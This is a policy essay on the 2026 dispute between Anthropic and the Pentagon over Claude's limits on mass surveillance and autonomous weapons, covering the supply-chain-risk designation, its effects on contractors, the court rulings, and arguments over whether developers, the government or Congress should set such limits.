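Many of the associations' members could not switch from Claude as easily as a company that only gives its staff a chatbot. They had used Claude to write code at every level of their products, and they often could not tell afterwards which lines it had written. Others used it to test their software's security, including for certifications the government requires. Some members estimated that replacing Claude would take at least six months, and many had found no adequate substitute for some of their work.

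Under the procurement rules, the designation applies to anything a contractor uses to perform a contract, so a company may have to remove Claude from its own engineering work even if it never delivers the model to the Pentagon. A company bidding on a new contract must request a waiver or redesign its offer. A contractor with an existing contract must report what it is doing to reduce the risk, and may then have to change the product and the contract.

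The Pentagon's March instructions gave contracting officers 30 days to notify contractors, and gave contractors 180 days to certify in writing that they had complied. But TechNet and the other associations wrote that officials were demanding compliance within days or weeks. Only the department's chief information officer could grant exemptions, which were temporary and limited to "rare and extraordinary circumstances".

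Members also did not know whether the contractor boycott could apply to code that Claude had already written for commercial customers, or whether a cloud company that hosts Claude among dozens of other models would have to drop Claude. Judge Lin had blocked the boycott a month earlier, but the government was still defending it on appeal. The August ruling removed most of that uncertainty by setting the boycott aside, but the burdens of the Section 4713 designation remain.

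The associations feared the same thing could happen to their members. Many technology companies sell to the government on their ordinary commercial terms, as Congress has encouraged for 30 years, and those terms often restrict how customers may use a product. The associations warned that companies will reconsider whether government business is worth the risk if the Pentagon can turn a disagreement over such terms into a security finding. They also argued that forcing contractors to exclude Claude could interfere with the contractors' own speech. That argument seems weak, since a company that swaps one coding tool for another rarely changes any message of its own.

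The brief is advocacy, gives no total cost, and names no company that lost a contract. But the practical problems it describes are easy to believe because they follow from the procurement rules and from how programmers use AI.

### What lawyers told contractors after September

Legal advice became more cautious as the case went on. Soon after the February posts, *Understanding the Potential Anthropic Ban*, by the law firm Blank Rome, told contractors to avoid "precipitous action based on social media announcements alone". By 10 March there were formal designations, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) advised contractors to check their contracts for supply chain clauses and to expect instructions from the Pentagon and the larger contractors above them. After Judge Lin's March injunction, A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* reminded contractors that they still had duties under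 Section 4713.

After the D.C. Circuit ruled, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

The law does not require contractors to drop Claude entirely, because the Section 4713 designation covers only their work for the Pentagon. But separating that work from the rest can be expensive. A company might sell nearly the same logistics software to the Army and to hospitals, with programmers who use Claude for both. It could lawfully keep Claude for the hospital version, but it would need to separate the code, the tools and perhaps the staff, and then certify to the Pentagon that no work done with Claude had ended up in the Army version. A small company might well decide that dropping Claude is cheaper.

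For a company in that position, the lawful designation has much the same effect as the boycott that Judge Lin struck down, except that the company makes the decision itself. A large contractor with separate military and civilian divisions may decide to keep Claude.

Burke Kappler, a lawyer at the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), was more concerned with contractors' own terms than with their use of Claude. In its analysis, CCIA called the decision troubling and told technology suppliers to pay close attention to the majority's broad definition of supply chain risk. Kappler wrote that the decision had turned a law against foreign cyber espionage into "a potentially coercive mechanism for federal procurement". A supplier that restricts the Pentagon's use of its software, even in an ordinary license, now has to consider whether the restriction could count against it. Most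 suppliers will never face a designation, because the Pentagon needs their products and has no dispute with them, but the possibility gives the Pentagon's negotiators more power.

CCIA had welcomed Judge Lin's ruling in August. On the day of the September decision, CCIA president Matt Schruers said that the decision "should alarm any government contractor", as Jones (2026) reported in *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute*. He added that penalizing companies without proper process would also worry investors. CCIA's disappointment is unsurprising because it had joined the trade associations' brief, and its statement does not commit its member companies.

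### Anthropic's own business with the government

Anthropic has kept its two limits and lost most of its military work. In February it said "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position, and it has since refused to agree to the Pentagon's term.

Civilian business recovered sooner. On 3 April, a week after Judge Lin's first injunction, the General Services Administration restored Anthropic's products to their status before Trump's ban. According to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, agencies could again connect Claude to their systems, use it in the GSA's chat tool and buy it through the government's main purchasing schedule. This is the clearest practical benefit Anthropic got from the court in San Francisco, though no agency had to buy anything.

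On 21 April Trump said that Anthropic was "shaping up" and that a deal for military use was possible, according to a CNBC headline that the trade associations cited. The Pentagon still kept moving its work elsewhere, even though the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos.

Constantin reports that, according to the Pentagon's chief technology officer, about 90 percent of the department's classified AI work had moved off Anthropic's models by September. The officer expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. If that happened, even a complete victory for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit would not bring the business back quickly, because the Pentagon would have working replacements and would be free to keep them.

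The dispute may also hurt the rest of Anthropic's business. In the prospectus for its public share sale, Anthropic warned that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and that customers might delay purchases, buy elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports a similar warning about lost revenue. Companies list almost every imaginable risk in a prospectus, partly because investors can sue over one they left out. The warnings therefore don't prove that customers are leaving, but they do mean that Anthropic won't tell investors the August ruling has solved its problem.

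### Are developers freer to keep limits?

The known contracts give no sign that the ruling has led other developers to seek stricter limits on government use. OpenAI, Google and xAI all accepted lawful-use terms in the months after the Pentagon began to demand them, before Judge Lin's final ruling. A developer that felt safer because of the ruling might ask for stricter limits when its contract comes up for renewal, but there has been little time for that, and the September decision came only a month after the ruling.

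The contracts show that a developer can get some limits from the Pentagon if it also accepts the general term. OpenAI's promise on purchased data is the best example. The Pentagon gave up little by accepting it, since OpenAI's models were not going to the intelligence agencies anyway, and the promise let both sides say that the law already forbade mass surveillance. Anthropic had asked for a limit based on its own judgment about what its models should do. The Pentagon may have found OpenAI's wording easier to accept because agreeing to it did not mean conceding that a supplier could set rules for the military.

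Commentators have mostly predicted that developers will be more cautious. In March, a lawyer named Powers presumed that the Pentagon would make the same demand of other AI companies that want classified work, according to Blank Rome's *DOD-Anthropic Fallout Sends Warning Signal to Contractors*. Press reports about Google and xAI support that prediction. After the September decision, Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggested that contractors may become more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon. When Anthropic asked for a rehearing, it argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

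The prediction that companies will stay silent is plausible but will be difficult to confirm, because a company that decides not to criticize the Pentagon rarely announces it. Silence would also weaken the company's case in court if the Pentagon acted against it anyway, because it would have little evidence of retaliation.

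## Should the developer or the government decide how the military uses AI?

Neither court answered this question. Judge Lin decided how the government may treat a developer that disagrees with it, and the D.C. Circuit decided what one procurement statute allows. Commentators have addressed the question, but they disagree less than their language suggests. Even Anthropic's sharpest critics accept that it may decline government work, and Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon may buy from other companies. The dispute is about whether a developer may sell to the military while prohibiting some uses, and whether the law alone limits military use well enough.

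### The case for the government

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by former Trump officials, filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit. Joel Thayer, the lawyer who filed it, criticized the August ruling the next day in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He conceded that judges may review national security decisions and that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he objected to a company becoming part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

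Thayer's argument has two premises. One is that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. The other is that a supplier creates a risk whenever it can withhold, alter or put conditions on a critical technology, even if it doesn't want to sabotage anything.

AFPI's chief legal affairs officer made a third argument when the think tank filed its brief in April. In *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, O'Neill (2026) argued that a company that markets itself as indispensable to the country's future can't then choose when the country may use its product to defend itself. This is the weakest of the three arguments, because Anthropic never promised unlimited use and the Pentagon had been using Claude under the two limits since 2024.

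The premise about risk is much better, because the Pentagon and Anthropic could both act in good faith and still read the same limit differently. Suppose an intelligence officer wants Claude to search the messages of a foreign network, and thousands of Americans turn out to be in contact with it. Anthropic allows foreign intelligence work but forbids mass surveillance of Americans, and this search seems to involve both. The officer might hesitate, or Anthropic might object later and train the next model differently. Judge Katsas had a similar worry. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes him as writing that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform functions the Pentagon "deems contractually authorized and necessary".

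The obvious objection to the word "veto" is that the buyer accepted the limit and the seller had no technical means of enforcing it. Thayer could reply that the bargain changes once the military has built its work around a model, because it can't switch to another one on the day of a mission. That is true, but it is a reason for clearer limits, a second supplier and a guaranteed transition period. The Pentagon had reportedly replaced Claude in most of its classified work by September, so the dependence was serious but did not last very long.

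The premise about accountability is also incomplete, because voters can't hold officials responsible for things they never hear about. The fullest version of this objection is in *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed in support of Anthropic by the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, government lawyers secretly approved warrantless wiretapping by the National Security Agency, and the public did not see their reasoning for years. When people sue over surveillance, the government typically argues that they can't show it spied on them, or that the case would expose state secrets.

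Defenders of the Pentagon can answer that intelligence work needs secrecy, that congressional committees oversee it for the public, and that nobody elected Anthropic. Secret lawmaking by officials is a good reason to want some outside check on them, but it doesn't follow that a software company should be the check.

### The case for the developer

Amodei defended the two limits on different grounds, and a developer's expertise supports one of them much better than the other.

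His objection to autonomous weapons was mostly about reliability. A developer has trained the model, watched it fail and fixed some of the failures, so it has a good idea of what the model can't yet do. An engine maker can similarly tell the air force not to exceed a certain temperature without trying to run the air force. The comparison is imperfect because the Pentagon also tests models itself and could accept a known error rate in a desperate situation. But a developer that thinks its model will kill the wrong people has a strong reason not to supply it for autonomous weapons.

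His objection to mass surveillance was mainly political. He wrote that it is legal only because the law "has not yet caught up" with what AI can do. Anthropic knows a lot about how quickly a model can combine scattered records, but it has no special knowledge of how much privacy Americans should have. Its expertise is a good reason for it to warn the public, but a weaker reason to let it decide the matter.

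Reliability also matters for surveillance. ACLU and CDT say police in the United States have wrongly arrested at least 12 people after relying on mistaken face recognition matches. Face recognition systems are quite different from Claude, so these arrests don't indicate Claude's error rate, but they show what happens when officials trust a wrong match.

A simpler argument doesn't depend on expertise. A brief quoted by the Society for the Rule of Law, a conservative lawyers' group, argues that a private company may design its products for lawful uses however it likes, and that the Pentagon may turn them down. Accepting this doesn't require trusting Anthropic's values, since the argument would equally protect a developer whose limits were unreasonable.

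Open Magazine raises the most serious objection to this view. If every defense contractor set its own moral limits on how its equipment could be used, one might refuse surveillance, another might refuse to support a particular war, and a third might block the use of its system in any country it considered an aggressor. The government's ability to act would then depend on the moral judgments of several companies. Those judgments can also change. Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in 2025, and the people the pledge was supposed to protect had no say in that decision.

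The usual reply is that if one company refuses, the government can buy from another, as the Pentagon did. This is a good reply while there are several capable suppliers. If every leading developer adopted the same limits, or if one developer were far ahead of the rest, a refusal would start to look like the veto Thayer described. When a competitor will do the work, a refusal does little harm to the military, but it also does little to protect anyone from surveillance, which is awkward for people who admire Anthropic's stand.

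It is also unclear how much Anthropic's limit would have prevented. ACLU and CDT cite press reports that the company did not object to Claude analyzing information collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). That may include material from Section 702 of the Act, which lets agencies target foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The government has nearly 300,000 such targets and collects hundreds of millions of communications a year, including those of Americans in touch with the targets. The phrase "mass surveillance" leaves open whether it covers searching that material for Americans.

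### Does "lawful" rule out mass surveillance?

Michael Dorf, a law professor at Cornell, questioned why Anthropic needed exceptions for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons in a contract for "any lawful purpose." In *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance*, published on Dorf on Law, he reasoned that such a contract should already exclude both, because mass surveillance is already unlawful and autonomous weapons would probably violate international law under present conditions.

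Dorf argued that Anthropic was right not to trust the Pentagon to interpret the law correctly. He also concluded that Trump and Hegseth refused the exceptions because they wanted to use AI in these ways. That conclusion goes too far. A buyer with no plans for the excluded uses may still refuse an exception, because granting it might lead every other supplier to ask for one.

The ACLU and CDT would reject the premise of Dorf's puzzle, because they think the law permits much of what most people would call mass surveillance. The disagreement is easiest to see with data the government already has.

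The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged in a 2021 memo that it had been buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. It kept the data in a separate database, which its staff could search with only internal approval. Suppose an analyst gives such a database to an AI model. The phones have no names attached, but the model can identify their owners by finding where each phone stays overnight and matching the address to public records. The analyst then asks which owners went to a certain mosque or protest. The agency now has a list of people sorted by religion or politics, without having intercepted a call or collected any new location data.

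It is hard to find a statute that forbids the military from buying data about Americans. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires agencies to get a warrant, court order or subpoena for certain data held by communications and computing services, but it does not cover data brokers. FISA does not explicitly regulate purchases. The Pentagon's 2016 intelligence manual lets staff deliberately collect "publicly available" information about Americans, which includes information the public can buy, if they reasonably believe a departmental function requires it.

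The Fourth Amendment offers more hope. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police needed a warrant to obtain seven days of a suspect's location records from phone companies, because the records reveal so much about a person's life. But the DIA has called *Carpenter* a narrow decision that doesn't address purchased data, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence has suggested that the company selling the data can consent on behalf of the people in it. The analyst's case is also harder because *Carpenter* was about obtaining records, while here the agency already has them and the new intrusion comes from analyzing them.

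The Pentagon could fairly respond that its analysts need a reason connected to their mission, and that making a list of protesters would not meet that requirement. Internal rules like this restrain people, but the Pentagon writes them, interprets them and can change them. In this example, as Open Magazine puts it, "lawful" may describe "a regulatory vacuum rather than a democratic endorsement".

A contract limit would therefore add some protection. OpenAI's amended agreement covers purchased data, so it appears to forbid the analyst's search, but only if the surveillance of Americans is intentional. The ACLU and CDT warn that agencies buy huge datasets to find foreigners, keep the Americans' records in them, and call collecting those records unintentional. An agency would find it difficult to excuse an explicit search for American protesters that way, but easier to excuse a search for "suspicious"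 patterns across the whole dataset.

### How much human judgment is "appropriate"?

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 addresses the equivalent problem for weapons. It applies to weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human involvement, as well as to less autonomous ones. The Pentagon must design these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

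The directive requires more than testing. Under the 2023 version, the Pentagon must guard against unintended attacks, and senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. But the deputy secretary can waive that review for an urgent military need, and Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, is one of the officials who approve development.

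The directive is also a department policy, not a statute. A weapon that violated it could still be "lawful" under a contract that permits all lawful uses, unless the contract mentions the directive separately, as OpenAI's does. The relevant law is mainly the laws of war, which require commanders to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid attacks likely to cause disproportionate harm. Those laws don't clearly require a person to approve each shot.

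The word "appropriate" is vague for a sensible reason. A ship under missile attack may have only seconds to respond, so its defensive guns can't wait for someone to approve each shot, whereas an officer planning to bomb a building usually has time to think. A standard needs to be flexible to cover both cases well, but a developer can't tell from such a flexible standard which uses it has agreed to.

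Open Magazine gives an example. An AI system could compile a list of targets, rank the people on it, recommend a weapon, choose the best moment and then give a human operator a few seconds to say yes or no. Because a human is involved, the Pentagon might well call the level of human judgment appropriate, though most people would think the machine had made the important decisions.

Anthropic's limit may not cover this case either. Amodei objected only to weapons with no human involved, so he would probably permit the system because the operator presses the button. Anthropic's limit is clearly stricter than the directive when a weapon runs entirely by itself, but it is nearly as vague as the directive on partly autonomous weapons, where militaries are more likely to use AI soon.

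A strict ban on autonomous weapons also has drawbacks. Dorf on Law points out that remote-controlled drones already keep soldiers out of danger, which many people cite as a benefit of autonomous weapons. The real advantages of autonomous weapons are that they react faster and keep working if the enemy jams their communications. Dorf has no firm view on whether using them would be wrong, or even a duty, if they someday killed fewer civilians than human soldiers or drone pilots do. He thinks the question is easier for now, because language models still make things up and are much more likely than people to escalate to nuclear war.

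Anthropic's reliability argument would be hard to maintain if models became good enough for autonomous weapons, as Amodei partly conceded when he offered to help bring them to that standard. Any rule about these weapons will need revising as error rates change, no matter who writes it.

### The case for Congress

EFF supported Anthropic in court, but it objects to having Americans' exposure to surveillance "decided in closed-door contract negotiations" between a few people at the military and an AI company. It blames Congress for failing to pass privacy laws and leaving the public dependent on "the whims of private companies".

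The Center for Constitutional Rights, a legal advocacy group, is far more hostile to Anthropic but reached a similar view about AI-assisted targeting. It and other human rights groups told the court that neither the company nor the Pentagon gets to decide for itself what use is safe or lawful. The groups also warned that if the military uses Claude to commit war crimes, Anthropic's officers could face prosecution along with officials. Their argument seems to depend more on enforcing existing law than on passing new laws, but it also denies that the company and the Pentagon can settle the question between themselves.

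Legislation would solve some problems that contracts can't. A statute would apply to every supplier, so the Pentagon couldn't avoid its limits by choosing the developer with the fewest scruples. It would also stay in force when a company got a new chief executive or the department a new secretary. Legislation would satisfy Thayer's demand for accountability, since members of Congress are elected too and debate most bills in public. The Constitution gives Congress power to make rules for the armed forces, and Congress has regulated the surveillance of Americans for decades. Both facts weigh against an objection Thayer might raise, that Congress should not direct military operations.

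But Congress has had plenty of time to legislate. In 2024 the House passed a bill to restrict government purchases of Americans' data, but the Senate never passed it. When Congress does legislate, officials may interpret the law too broadly. One surveillance law let the government demand business records "relevant" to foreign intelligence investigations. As the ACLU and CDT recount, the government secretly decided that nearly all domestic phone records were relevant, and the NSA collected them for almost a decade.

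That history is a reason to write better laws, though it should also lower expectations of them. A law about AI surveillance would need to cover analysis as well as collection. If Congress only banned new purchases, the analyst in the earlier example could keep searching the old database. Congress could require a court order before an agency uses AI to identify Americans in bulk data, and make agencies keep records of these searches that a court can inspect. For weapons, it could require meaningful human approval of attacks on people, with an exception for urgent defense, and set a date to review the rule. "Meaningful" would be difficult to define, but legislators would at least have to defend their definition.

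EFF wants Congress to legislate and defends Anthropic's right to refuse in the meantime. This position is more persuasive than any of the simple answers. Anthropic's limits are reasonable as a temporary measure by a company that believes the law has a dangerous gap. They would be a poor permanent system because they bind only one supplier, which can drop them at any time.

### How the September decision affected the debate

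The September decision mostly made people more confident of what they already thought. Thayer had written in August that the D.C. Circuit would decide whether a supplier's conditions can be a risk without any intent to sabotage, and the majority agreed with him that they can. In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a ‘Supply Chain Risk’*, the conservative blogger Leslie Eastman (2026) welcomed the decision as confirming Hegseth's "central point", that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. But Anthropic had never disputed that. The majority's more controversial step was to let the Pentagon designate Anthropic a supply chain risk when it could have bought another model instead.

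Critics of the government became more worried about companies other than Anthropic. The trade association CCIA welcomed the August ruling and later warned every government contractor. In February Amodei had mainly defended two particular limits, but in its October petition Anthropic stressed that any American business could be punished for refusing a Pentagon demand.

The supporters of a rehearing, among them former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians, had already backed Anthropic in the spring. According to Law360, they argued that the company's position strengthens America's lead in AI and fits Catholic teaching. The claim about America's lead is plausible if good engineers and companies would otherwise avoid defense work, though the Pentagon would say that restrictions slow it down. Panetta's support is notable mainly because he was also defense secretary from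 2011 to 2013, which makes it harder to dismiss usage limits as the idea of people who have never been responsible for a military operation.

EFF was writing about the August ruling, but the September decision makes EFF's call for Congress to act more urgent. If the Pentagon can designate developers for restricting their own products, fewer of them will want to set limits where the law has none.
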